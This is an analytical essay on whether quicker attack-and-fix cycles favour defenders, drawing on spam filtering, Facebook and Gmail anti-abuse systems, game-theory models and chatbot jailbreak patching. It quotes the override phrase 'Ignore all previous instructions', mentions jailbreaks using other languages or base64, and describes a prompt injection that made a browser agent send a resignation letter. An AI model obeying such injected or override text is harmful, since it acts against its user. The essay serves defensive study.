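# Does faster attacker-defender iteration favor defense in deployed AI systems?

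## How attackers and defenders adapt to each other

Spam filters, fraud checks on card payments, malware scanners and chatbots are deployed systems that run in public, where some people want them to fail. Spammers want their mail to reach the inbox, thieves want stolen cards to be accepted, and a few chatbot users want instructions that the developer has trained the model to withhold. When defenders notice an attack, they change the system, and the attackers then change their methods. Security researchers usually call this an arms race. The response loop is the repeating sequence of attack, detection, fix and changed attack. An adaptive attacker is one who changes methods in response to the specific defense in place.

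AI tools can shorten several steps of that loop, but whether this helps defenders is unclear. Shipping a fix in an hour rather than a week leaves the hole open for less time, but the fix also protects for less time if attackers get around it faster. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports that experts from each of five fields (child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism) thought generative AI can empower both attackers and defenders. The study consulted only one group of experts per field, so this is informed opinion rather than a measurement of who gains more.

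### Classifiers, guardrails and jailbreaks

Many of these defenses use a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and legitimate mail. To build one, engineers collect old messages that people have labeled, and a training program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call this supervised learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST. The classifier typically gives each new message a score, and the mail service blocks messages that score above some threshold. To update the filter, engineers collect and label newer messages, train the classifier again and replace the old version. Labeling is often the slow part because someone first has to find out whether a message or payment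 was an attack, and this wait is called the label delay.

No threshold perfectly separates spam from legitimate messages. A lower threshold catches more spam but also produces more false positives, which are legitimate messages, files, payments or requests that the defense wrongly blocks. A defender in a hurry can stop almost any attack by blocking almost everything, but this would produce too many false positives.

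Updating a classifier from fresh data also carries a risk, because attackers can plant misleading examples in that data. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, calls this poisoning and distinguishes it from evasion, in which the attacker disguises an input to get past a finished classifier. A defender who retrains every hour has less time to inspect the new data.

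Chatbots have two kinds of defense. The first is fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples after its main training on large amounts of text. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for safety, these examples can pair forbidden requests with the responses the model should give. The second is a guardrail, a separate classifier that screens the model's inputs or outputs. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers training models to refuse and then backing up those refusals with filters after release. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help these defenses should prevent. Some jailbreaks are very simple, such as asking in another language or writing the request in base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings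 of letters and digits.

### The four phases of the loop

In their survey, Biggio and Roli illustrate the arms race with email spam. Spammers had been evading text filters by misspelling words typical of spam and adding words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they began putting the whole message inside an attached image, which text filters could not read, and they sent a great deal of this image spam in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded by storing fingerprints of known spam images to recognize repeats, and by running character-recognition software to extract the text from suspect images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs. Defenders moved on to classifiers that used the image's visual features instead of its words. Image spam later declined, though Biggio and Roli do not establish that this last countermeasure caused the decline, and spammers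 kept inventing new tricks.

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the system that protected Facebook from spam and phishing. It divides the cycle in which attackers and defenders adapt to each other into four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | What the defender tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The attack gets through and the defender has not noticed | Attacker | Shorten it, through user reports and better anomaly detection |
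| Detect | The defender has noticed and is still building a response | Attacker | Shorten it, through quicker ways to build and ship classifiers |
| Defense | The response works and the attacker has not noticed | Defender | Lengthen it, by hiding the response |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is reworking the attack | Defender | Lengthen it, by relying on features that are expensive to change |

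The attacker wants the opposite in every row. Despite its name, the second phase, Detect, begins after the defender has spotted the attack. It belongs to the attacker because harmful messages still get through while engineers train a model and load it. Attack and Detect together make up the response time, which runs from the start of a new attack until a working fix protects users.

The length of the Mutate phase depends on how hard it is for the attacker to get a blocked attack working again. Rewording a message is easy. Sending it from different network addresses is harder, and when Facebook began to use address features, attackers had to turn to networks of hijacked computers and proxies. Adding noise to the spam images was an easy change, like rewording. Hiding the response affects the Defense phase instead. Facebook could let a suspected phishing account keep seeing its own messages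 after hiding them from everyone else, so that the phisher had no quick sign of the block.

### Who speeds up

The effect of faster iteration depends on which side gets faster. Suppose a defender takes two days to fix an attack, and the attacker then takes eight days to notice the fix and get around it. The attack works 20 percent of the time. If only the defender doubles its speed, the attack works for one day in nine, or 11 percent of the time. If only the attacker does, it works for two days in six, or 33 percent. If both do, it works for one day in five, which is still 20 percent, but there are twice as many rounds in the same period.

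The last case, in which both sides speed up, is hard to judge because harm can rise or fall even though the percentage stays the same. Where damage compounds, two short outbreaks do less harm than one long one of the same total length. Stein and colleagues chart a phishing campaign on Facebook that started with a small set of accounts and grew by stealing more, until the system detected it in the eighth hour. Stopping such a campaign at hour four would prevent much more than half of the messages. More rounds also force the attacker to rebuild more often. But the defender has to ship more fixes with less time to test each one, and any of them can block legitimate users.

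*Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that evolves against a behavioral detector, gives another reason, besides shorter exposure, why a defender might benefit from speeding up alone. The attacker learns what works by trying variants on live machines, and each trial risks discovery. A new release of the detector makes much of that knowledge useless, so frequent small updates set the attacker back even when each one barely improves detection. The argument is weaker where attackers can get a copy of the detector and practice on it in private, because those trials carry little risk.

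Dave Chismon, one of the chief technology officers at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the case that attackers will speed up more. In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, he argues that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers can. Martin (2026) summarizes his reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets an unmistakable signal of success, because the exploit works or the planted software connects back to the attacker, and automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no such signal. It also takes place on the live system, where a bad patch can take down the remote-access network and cause the kind of disruption an attacker wants, so a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

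Chismon is writing about company networks, and his second reason is weaker where a mistake is easy to undo. For example, an engineer can roll back a bad spam rule in minutes. Guidance from Chismon's agency lists reversibility among the things to check before automating a defense.

By the autumn of 2026, attackers and defenders were both getting faster, at least at finding software flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that the head of the NCSC credited AI with letting vendors find and fix flaws faster than ever, and warned that attackers could now discover and exploit old flaws on a new scale. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked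 rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the attackers' speed mostly hurt organizations that had neglected basic precautions. This suggests that a vendor's quick fixes do little for customers who are slow to apply them.

### Reacting to attacks and anticipating them

Biggio and Roli distinguish between reactive and proactive defense. A reactive designer studies attacks after attackers launch them and fixes whatever they exploited. A proactive, or anticipatory, designer simulates plausible attacks before release, builds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. Biggio and Roli object to relying on reactive defense because it cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before.

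Jailbreak patching, as Williams-King and colleagues described it in early 2025, was mostly reactive and slow. By their count, the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" overrode developers' instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Bloggers could maintain lists of working jailbreaks, while each new defense took substantial effort and generalized poorly to other types of attack. Williams-King and colleagues attribute the problem more to resources than to speed, because a defender cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defenses. If that is right, faster iteration will not be enough, and defenders need a different design that makes attacks require far more resources. Their position paper reasons largely by analogy with older software security, so it supports the concern but does not measure the gap in resources.

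Some theoretical work is more favorable to reactive defense. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves that a reactive defender can do about as well over time as the best fixed plan made in advance, provided that it learns from all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest one. The proof also assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can move its budget around freely. A spam filter comes close to meeting those conditions, but a model that might help someone build a weapon may not, because a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

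A company can both attack and defend its own system. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for Atlas, a browser in which an AI agent reads pages and acts for the user. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent obeys them instead of the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates these attacks as particularly difficult to defend against because they arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls.

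OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent. The model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent against it and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises the draft, repeating the process several times before settling on a final version. In one test, it wrote an email that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that succeeded and adjusts the safeguards around it. Attacks that outsiders have already launched can go into the same loop.

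When this works, the Attack and Detect phases happen inside the company and the attack never reaches users. OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it does not disclose the agent's reasoning traces to them. But the benefit depends on the internal attacker finding the holes that real attackers would find, and the post includes no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

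### What it means to favor defense

The claim that faster attacker-defender iteration favors defense could mean that it reduces total harm, lowers the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed), or makes attacks unprofitable. It can do one of these without doing the others.

Stein and colleagues reason mostly about total harm. They would rather ship a classifier with a 2 percent false-positive rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than one with a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. The second classifier is more accurate, but the first is better when judged by the number of people hurt, as long as that number includes the legitimate users whom the defense blocks.

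Success rates are also hard to interpret because attackers can retry. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an update issued between the annual reports, found that the success rates of prompt-injection attacks had been falling, but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had 10 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 50 percent chance of success over 10 tries would mean about 7 percent per try, and 20 tries would raise the chance to 75 percent. Real attempts are not independent, because an adaptive attacker learns from failures. A defense that blocks most single attempts can therefore still fail against a persistent attacker, and cheaper, faster attempts make this more likely.

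Barth and colleagues set success aside and look at the attacker's accounts. Their measure is the return on attack:

return on attack = what the attacker gains ÷ what the attack costs

Under this measure, the defender wins when an attack costs more than it brings in, even if the attack succeeds every time. The measure fits attackers who want money, such as spammers and card thieves, better than those who act out of malice or for a government.

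Suppose a better filter cuts the share of phishing messages that reach an inbox from 2 percent to 1 percent, while AI tools let the phisher send four times as many messages for the same money. Twice as many messages now reach inboxes, and each delivered message costs the phisher half as much. The phisher does more harm and makes more profit, even though the success rate has halved.

It also matters whose harm is counted. Barth and colleagues imagine that attackers who no longer earn enough from one target will attack a different organization or start a legitimate business. Either outcome is a success for the defender who drove them off, but if they attack another organization, the total harm may stay the same.

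## What simple models predict when the loop speeds up

A short calculation shows how the length of the loop affects whether an attack is still worthwhile. Its formula and figures are invented for illustration.

### Profit per hour

Suppose an attack works for *a* hours before a fix reaches users, and the fix then holds for *d* hours before the attacker gets around it. (In terms of Facebook's four phases, *a* covers Attack and Detect, and *d* covers Defense and Mutate.) While the attack works, it earns *v* dollars an hour. Getting a blocked attack working again costs *c* dollars, which is the rebuild cost. One full cycle lasts a + d hours, brings in a·v dollars and costs c dollars, so:

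attacker's profit per hour = (a·v − c) ÷ (a + d)

Suppose a spammer's attack works for 12 hours and then stays blocked for 36. The attack earns $100 an hour while it works, and each rebuild costs $500. A 30-day month allows 15 such cycles, each with a profit of $700.

| Who gets faster | a (hours) | d (hours) | c | Profit per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 36 | $500 | $10,500 |
| Defender, twice as fast | 6 | 36 | $500 | about $1,700 |
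| Attacker, twice as fast | 12 | 18 | $500 | $16,800 |
| Both, twice as fast | 6 | 18 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Both, twice as fast, with cheap rebuilding | 6 | 18 | $50 | $16,500 |

In the fourth row, attacker and defender both adapt faster by a similar factor (a two-sided speed-up). The attack still works a quarter of the time, so the spammer still takes in $18,000 a month. But the spammer now has to pay for 30 rebuilds instead of 15, which raises the total rebuild cost from $7,500 to $15,000. The victims lose as much as before, and they benefit only if the profit falls so far that the spammer quits.

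The spammer should quit once a·v is less than c, which happens when *a* falls below c/v, here five hours. Below that point every cycle loses money, so reworking the attack faster makes the spammer lose money faster.

The last row is less encouraging for defenders. Tools that help an attacker rework an attack faster will often make the work cheaper too. If the rebuild cost had halved along with the cycle, the profit would have stayed at $10,500. When both sides speed up, then, the attacker is worse off only if the rebuild cost falls by a smaller percentage than the cycle length. At $50 a rebuild, the defender would have to respond within half an hour to make the attack unprofitable, which is hard for anyone who waits for user reports.

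The formula assumes that an attack earns money at a steady rate. Halving *a* would hurt an attack more if it grows over time, like the phishing campaign on Facebook, and would hardly affect one that makes nearly all its money in the first hour.

### When both sides pay to move

Defending also takes resources. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a game in which two players compete for one resource, such as a password or a server. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, and keeps it until the other player moves. The moves are secret, so a player finds out who had control only by moving. Each move carries a fixed penalty. A player's score is their share of time in control minus their average penalty per unit of time.

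It helps to express the cost of a move as the hours of control needed to earn it back. For the spammer above, that is five hours for a $500 rebuild.

In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals and neither can see the other's timing. Suppose an attacker needs five hours of control per move to break even. If the defender moves every eight hours, an attacker's move lands on average in the middle of an interval and gains only four hours of control, so the attacker does best by not playing. In general, a defender deters this kind of attacker by moving at intervals shorter than twice the attacker's break-even time.

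An attacker who learns when the defender last moved is harder to drive out. Someone with a stolen password, for example, can notice a reset by trying to log in. Against a regular schedule, this attacker moves right after the defender and holds the resource for the whole interval. To drive the attacker out, the defender now has to move at intervals shorter than five hours, the c/v threshold in the profit formula. A defender who cannot keep up that pace should avoid a regular schedule. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that if the defender's moves come at suitably random times, knowing when the last one came does not help the attacker predict the next. In their simulations, a fixed wait followed by a random one raised the defender's score by 15 to 140 percent over purely random timing.

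Moving fast is worthwhile only if each move subtracts little from a player's score. A defender who drives out the better-informed attacker keeps control all the time. At the slowest pace that achieves this, the defender scores 1 − k₀/k₁, where k₀ is the amount each move subtracts from the defender's score and k₁ is the same amount for the attacker. If a defensive move subtracts the value of one hour of control and an attack subtracts five, the defender scores 0.8. If both subtract five, the defender scores zero because the deductions equal the full value of control. The researchers see promise in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can rebuild from a clean copy with little effort.

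The game also has an equilibrium, a pair of speeds at which neither player gains by changing pace alone. In the version with regular, unseen moves, where a move again costs the defender one hour and the attacker five, the defender moves every 10 hours at equilibrium and the attacker every 50. The attacker then has control 10 percent of the time. If new tools halve both costs, both players move twice as often, but the attacker's share of control stays the same. If only the attacker's cost falls, from five hours to half an hour, the attacker moves every two hours and the defender every four, and the attacker has control 75 percent of the time. Control in this game depends on the players' relative costs, and a faster pace is mostly a side effect of lower costs.

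*FlipIt* assumes that every defensive move works, which favors the defender. This is realistic for a password reset, which locks out a thief even if nobody knew about the theft, but much less realistic for a spam filter, because retraining it on the wrong examples leaves the weakness in place. According to *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024), later researchers have changed other parts of the game by limiting how often players can move, making control worth less the later it comes, and adding versions with several resources. In some of those versions the attacker needs only one resource, and in others all of them.

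### Many attempts against several layers

Defense in depth uses several independent defenses, and an attacker must get past all of them. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), has modeled how well these layers hold up when AI makes attacks faster and more numerous.

In the model that Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calls a delay strategy, no layer has to stop the attacker for good. Each one only has to take some time to beat, and during that time the defender may notice the intruder and throw them out. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which the defender detects intruders, and τ (tau) the time an attacker needs to beat one layer. If detection is equally likely at every moment, the chance of beating one layer unnoticed is e^(−λτ). For n layers, the chances multiply:

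chance that one attack gets through = e^(−λτn)

The product λτ is the time the attacker needs to beat a layer divided by the average time the defender needs to notice. When the two times are equal, λτ is 1, and the attacker gets past one layer unnoticed 37 percent of the time and past ten layers about once in 22,000 attempts.

If both sides become twice as fast, λ doubles and τ halves, so the product stays the same and each attack is as likely to fail as before. But the attacker can now fit twice as many attacks into a month, and the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N. Working this out for a few cases gives:

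| Attempts (N) | Layers (n) | λτ | Chance of at least one breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 | about 4% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | about 36% |
| 10,000 | 13 | 1 | about 2% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.0002% |

A tenfold speed-up on both sides moves the defender from the first row of the table to the second. Three additional layers more than offset this change. Lohn is fairly optimistic that defenders can cope with sheer numbers of attacks because attackers have to multiply their attempts to cancel out each layer the defender adds.

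The chance of a breach depends far more on the two sides' relative speed than on the speed of the whole contest. In the last two rows, only one side doubles its speed, and the number of attempts stays at 1,000. A breach is almost certain when the attacker speeds up, but the chance drops to about one in 500,000 when the defender does.

Lohn thinks it is hard to predict how AI will change relative speeds, partly because many steps are already about as fast as they can be. Phishing depends on a person responding, and encrypting a disk takes the same time whether a person or an AI gives the command. Defenders can also slow attackers down, for example by locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions, which raises τ without improving detection.

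The calculation assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently of each other, and that layers do too. A thousand copies of the same worm will usually all fail or all succeed, but Lohn worries that AI could supply the variety that worms lack. In an earlier paper, *Defense in Depth* (2019), Lohn used a dependence factor to show what happens when layers don't fail independently. If each extra layer is 1.5 times as likely to fail when the others have failed, the chance of a breach in the first row of the table rises from 4 percent to about 83 percent. Two filters trained on the same past attacks could easily have this problem.

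The 2019 paper also looks at defenders who repair broken layers during an attack. Against one attacker, the number of layers must exceed the defender's repair time, including the time to find the break, divided by the attacker's time to break a layer. A defender who takes ten times as long to repair a layer as the attacker takes to break one can therefore hold out with 11 layers. The required number grows in proportion to the number of attackers, so 100 attackers would call for more than 1,000 layers. Lohn considers this approach untenable for organizations with many attackers, unless they can repair quickly and impose long delays.

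### Attackers who learn from failure

In the calculations so far, each attempt starts from scratch. Lohn's 2025 paper also considers attackers who remember what worked. An attacker tries one layer repeatedly until it breaks, then moves on to the next, and the broken layer stays broken for that attacker. Each attempt carries some risk of detection. When the defender detects an attacker, the defender uses the logs to identify and repair every layer that attacker broke.

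If each attempt has a chance p of breaking a layer, the attacker fails (1 − p)/p times on average before succeeding. Lohn puts the chance of getting through all n layers undetected at u^(n(1−p)/p), where u is the chance that an attempt goes unnoticed. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each attempt has a 5 percent chance of breaking a layer, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts. The formula gives less than a 5 percent chance that any attacker gets through undetected. Doubling the number of layers cuts this to roughly one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers raises it only to about 9 percent.

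These figures are too favorable to the defender, because the formula gives every attacker the average number of failures. Among 100,000 attackers, some will break layers on the first or second try by luck, and they are the ones who get in. Allowing for luck, the chance of getting past one layer unnoticed is p/(1 − (1 − p)u), which is 51 percent here instead of 38 percent. With 15 layers, the chance that at least one attacker gets through becomes about 99 percent. It takes 22 layers to bring it back to about 4 percent. Lohn's broader point still holds, since seven more layers are enough against 100,000 attackers, but the 15 in his example are not.

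Lohn also assumes that attackers do not share what they learn, reasoning that defenders might be listening. But the bloggers who kept lists of working jailbreaks did share what they learned. On the other hand, he leaves out that defenders benefit when a repair prompted by one attacker also stops others using the same hole.

By the end of 2025, Lohn sounded more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarizes an op-ed in which he argues that AI-assisted hacking threatens to break down defense in depth when attackers adapt and operate at large scale.

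### Defenders who learn from attacks

Defenders can learn too, and Barth and colleagues proved that a reactive defender can nearly match the best fixed plan. They model a system as a network of steps, such as breaking into a web server and then into the database behind it. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the steps, and the more it spends on a step, the more expensive that step is to attack. In each round, the defender divides the budget, the attacker picks a path knowing exactly how it was divided, and the defender then sees which path the attacker took.

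The defender gives each step a weight that grows by a percentage every time an attacker uses it, with faster growth for steps that are easier to defend. The defender divides the budget in proportion to the weights, so money gradually moves from steps attackers ignore to steps they use. The percentage shrinks as attacks accumulate, which keeps the defender from overreacting to the latest one. If it were very large, the defender would spend nearly the whole budget on the steps used in the last attack and leave the other steps open.

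With this method, the attacker's return on attack ends up at most 1 + ε times what it would be against the best fixed defense, where ε (epsilon) can be as small as the defender likes, given enough rounds. This is a demanding comparison because the fixed defense is chosen with advance knowledge of the whole system. According to the paper's introduction, the game must last at least on the order of 1/ε rounds, but the condition in the theorem grows with 1/ε². Halving ε can therefore take about four times as many rounds.

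Even for a system with two equally exposed entry points, the theorem guarantees a return within 10 percent of the ideal only after about 28,000 attacks. With ten entry points, it takes more than 80 times as many. These are worst-case guarantees, and a defender may do well much sooner. A separate bound shows that after only 100 attacks on the two-entry system, the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds what the best fixed defense would have allowed by at most 8 percent of the defender's budget.

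All of these bounds are on the number of attacks, regardless of the time between them. If both sides speed up, the defender reaches a given level of skill in fewer days but suffers just as many attacks along the way. A large mail service can tolerate 28,000 spam messages while its filter improves, but a company wouldn't survive that many serious break-ins, and at two a year it will never have that many to learn from.

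The proof also assumes that the defender sees each attack before the next one arrives. Barth and colleagues suggest using intrusion detection systems and user metrics for this. In practice, defenders often learn which events were attacks only after a label delay, and some attacks are never discovered. If a bank learns about fraud 30 days late, a thief who doubles the pace of attacks gets twice as many attempts against the outdated defense, and retraining the fraud model in an hour instead of a day hardly helps.

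Early losses are a problem for the same reason. The defender spends nothing on a step until somebody attacks it, so the first attack on that step faces no defense there. The guarantee is of little use if that first attack is catastrophic, and the proof assumes that it isn't.

When these conditions hold, a defender can do better by reacting to attacks than by planning for them. For example, a defender may have ten identical servers, only one of which holds anything valuable, and not know which one attackers want. A defender who plans ahead can only spread the budget evenly, which gives the attacker ten times the return they would get against a well-informed defender. A reactive defender sees which server attackers target and moves the budget there.

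### Whether defenders can run out of holes to fix

In the game that Barth and colleagues analyze, no step is completely safe, so the contest never ends. Software may be different, because a program has a limited number of flaws and a proper fix removes one for good. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens in such cases when both sides increase their efforts together.

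Their model has a program with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D, and the defender fixes everything found. The attacker is left with the flaws that the defender missed:

usable flaws = A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker can expect to have 9 that still work. If better tools let each side find 50, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 each, the number falls to 9, and at 100 it is zero. Equal improvements therefore help the attacker until each side finds 50 flaws, and help the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps in a front and large ones can fill it.

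The pattern appears when four conditions all hold. A fully defended point must withstand attack. The defender must be able to fully defend every point at some level of spending, and spending less must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. Finally, the attacker's overall success must depend on success at individual points.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition, because the attacker keeps gaining as both sides fire more. Suppose each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting its target, the defender fires one at each incoming missile, and any missile that gets past hits the ship. If 10 missiles come in, one gets through on average, and if 100 come in, ten do. The defender can't solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way.

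Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing for future work. A defender probably could never cover every deceptive message, because attackers can word one in an enormous number of ways. The same is true of jailbreaks. If a defender can only block wordings one at a time, these attacks are more like missiles than software flaws. A defense that blocks whole families of wordings would make them more like flaws.

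The model simplifies even the software case. It adds no new flaws during the search, although programmers keep writing new code. It also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender benefits, because a flaw both have found is no use to the attacker. For a study of iteration, the model's most important limit is that it has only one round. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would usually leave the pattern intact, but they did not explore this in depth.

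The model also leaves out the delay between finding a flaw and protecting users from it. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) models patching and exploitation separately, and its results are less favorable to defenders. It finds that automating exploit writing helps attackers more than automating patch writing helps defenders, and that getting patches installed faster may matter more than either.

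### Where the models disagree

When both sides speed up, *FlipIt* and the profit formula give largely the same result. If both sides' costs fall in proportion to the speed-up, very little changes. If the attacker's costs stay the same, faster rounds reduce the attacker's profit and may end the attack. In Lohn's model, the same speed-up makes a breach more likely. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, it can help either side, depending on how much of the attack surface the defender already covers.

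The disagreement is partly about what counts as losing. Lohn calculates the chance that at least one attack succeeds, which is the right measure when one success is a disaster. By that measure, a spam filter would always lose, since some spam gets through every day.

The models also treat the attacker's costs differently. Attempts in Lohn's model are free, so attackers never give up. If an attempt instead costs one dollar, then with ten layers and a one in 22,000 chance of success, it is worth making only if a breach brings in more than $22,000. A two-sided speed-up doesn't change that figure, because each attempt is still as likely to fail, so it gives no new reason to attack to someone who would have lost money before. Attacking becomes more profitable if attempts get cheaper or the attacker gets faster relative to the defender. For attackers who don't care about money, Lohn's original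 calculation still applies.

The models also differ in what the defender can see. In Barth and colleagues' model, the defender sees every attack, while in *FlipIt* the defender learns nothing without making a move. Most real defenders are somewhere in between, and the closer they are to *FlipIt*, the less they can learn from a faster loop.

Many of these assumptions vary from case to case, so it is unsurprising that broader reviews have not found one answer. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine published arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. He concluded that the field is too varied to say in general which side AI will help.

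None of the models explicitly includes fixes that hurt legitimate users, but they are easy to add to the spam example. Suppose each fix produces false positives that cost customers $200, and that the victims' losses equal the spammer's takings. At the original pace, 15 fixes a month cost customers $3,000 on top of the $18,000 the spammer takes. When both sides double their speed, the spammer still takes $18,000, but the 30 fixes cost $6,000. Until the spammer gives up, the faster loop leaves the public $3,000 a month worse off.

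## Spam and phishing filters at Gmail and Facebook

Gmail and Facebook both spent years making their defenses faster, and engineers from both companies have described how spammers and phishers responded. *Modern anti-spam and E2E crypto* (Hearn, 2014) is a first-hand account of Gmail's work, written for a mailing list on encrypted messaging. Mike Hearn worked at Google for about seven and a half years, including four and a half on Gmail's anti-abuse team. The account is one participant's recollection, and he thinks his side won, so it is better evidence of how the filter worked than of how completely it defeated spammers.

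### How Gmail scored senders

The earliest filters blocked messages that matched a text pattern. Spammers got around them by randomizing the text, and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate mail. Gmail once made an Italian woman's mail disappear because "viagra" spans her first and last names, Olivia Gradina. Mail services then began sharing lists of the IP addresses (numerical network addresses) that spammers sent from. Hearn says this worked better because spammers had to pay for their addresses and lost each one once it was listed.

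Gmail's own filter went further and gave every sender a reputation. It worked roughly like this:

1. The filter works out which domain (a name such as example.com) most likely sent the message. Domains are harder to get than IP addresses and change less often.
2. It looks up the domain's reputation, a score from 0 to 100. A score of 70 means that about 30 percent of the domain's mail appears to be spam.
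3. Users react to the message. A few press the "Report spam" or "Not spam" button, and most leave the message alone, which counts as a sign that it was legitimate. The filter's own verdicts count too, but the buttons carry far more weight, so users can correct its mistakes.
4. The verdicts move the score up or down. The score is a moving average, so new verdicts gradually replace old ones, and a domain that starts spamming loses its good reputation.

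A new sender has no score, and Gmail has to let its first messages through because users can't show whether mail is spam unless they see it. Spammers therefore get a head start with every new domain and benefit from sending as much as possible before the score falls. The first version of the system calculated scores in large batches, so a new score took hours to settle. Google eventually replaced it with a system that updates scores continuously across data centers around the world.

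Hearn says a filter whose scores take three minutes to settle is "going to be outrun". If a spammer sends 10,000 messages a minute, a filter that takes three hours to respond lets through 1.8 million, and one that takes three minutes lets through 30,000. The faster filter lets through 98 percent fewer, but the spammer still makes money if 30,000 messages bring in more than a new domain costs. The break-even response time from the profit formula can therefore be very short when domains are cheap.

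Gmail therefore also made it harder for spammers to start again. Its filter scored many features of a message besides the sending domain, including the IP address and the domains in its links, and bad scores spread between them. If a message from an unknown IP address contains a link with a bad reputation, the address gets a bad reputation too, and other links sent from it become suspect. A spammer who buys new addresses and domains but forgets to change one old feature can lose all the new purchases at once.

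The more features the filter scores, the harder it is for a spammer to change them all at once. In an invented example, if a spammer has a 95 percent chance of disguising each feature and mistakes are independent, the chance of disguising 20 features is 36 percent. Real mistakes would not be independent. Hearn adds that spammers who send through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, have the most trouble because they cannot control exactly how each machine sends.

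Secrecy helps for the same reason. Spammers know that Gmail looks at IP addresses and links, but they don't know most of the other features it uses, so they probe to find out what to change. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, describes a spammer who discovered that the @ sign, which can appear in both email addresses and web links, confused Gmail's software, and briefly evaded detection. Bursztein advises releasing several changes to the defenses at once, and not rushing too much, so that attackers can't tell which change stopped them.

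This is nearly the opposite of the advice in *Whetstones*, the malware study, which favors frequent small updates. The difference may be that spam filters are less risky to test. Malware authors risk discovery with each trial on a live machine, but anyone can send a message to their own Gmail account and see whether it reaches the inbox. If only one thing about the filter has changed since yesterday, a few test messages may be enough to identify the change.

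### False reports and the price of an account

A filter that learns from its users also learns from spammers who pose as users. Because Gmail accounts are free, spammers could open large numbers of them, send spam to themselves and mark it as "not spam", and Hearn says they did. Speeding up the filter does not help against this form of poisoning, because scores that update within minutes respond to false reports as quickly as to honest ones.

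Facebook had the same problem, so its engineers scored the people who filed reports and limited how many reports counted. At Gmail, spammers at least had to send themselves real spam, which cost them something. The main protection was to make accounts expensive for anyone who needed thousands of them but free for everyone else.

Gmail opened its signups to the public in 2006. Messages sent from its website did not include the sender's IP address, so other mail services couldn't tell Gmail users apart, and they could hardly block a sender as large as Google. Spammers could hire people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep out automated signups, for $1 per thousand. Within months, more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam, according to *Abuse at scale* (2012), Hearn's slides from his time at Google.

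Over the next four years, the team built what was in effect a spam filter for signups. Hearn wrote a system that put a different encrypted program into the signup page each time. These programs detected automated signup scripts and were hard for spammers to reverse-engineer. Hearn says they eliminated the scripts. Users who looked suspicious also had to enter a code sent to their phone.

The effect shows in the price of ready-made accounts. A thousand Gmail accounts cost about $25 when the team started. By 2012, a thousand phone-verified accounts cost $120 to $150, and Hearn considered bulk spam uneconomic at that price.

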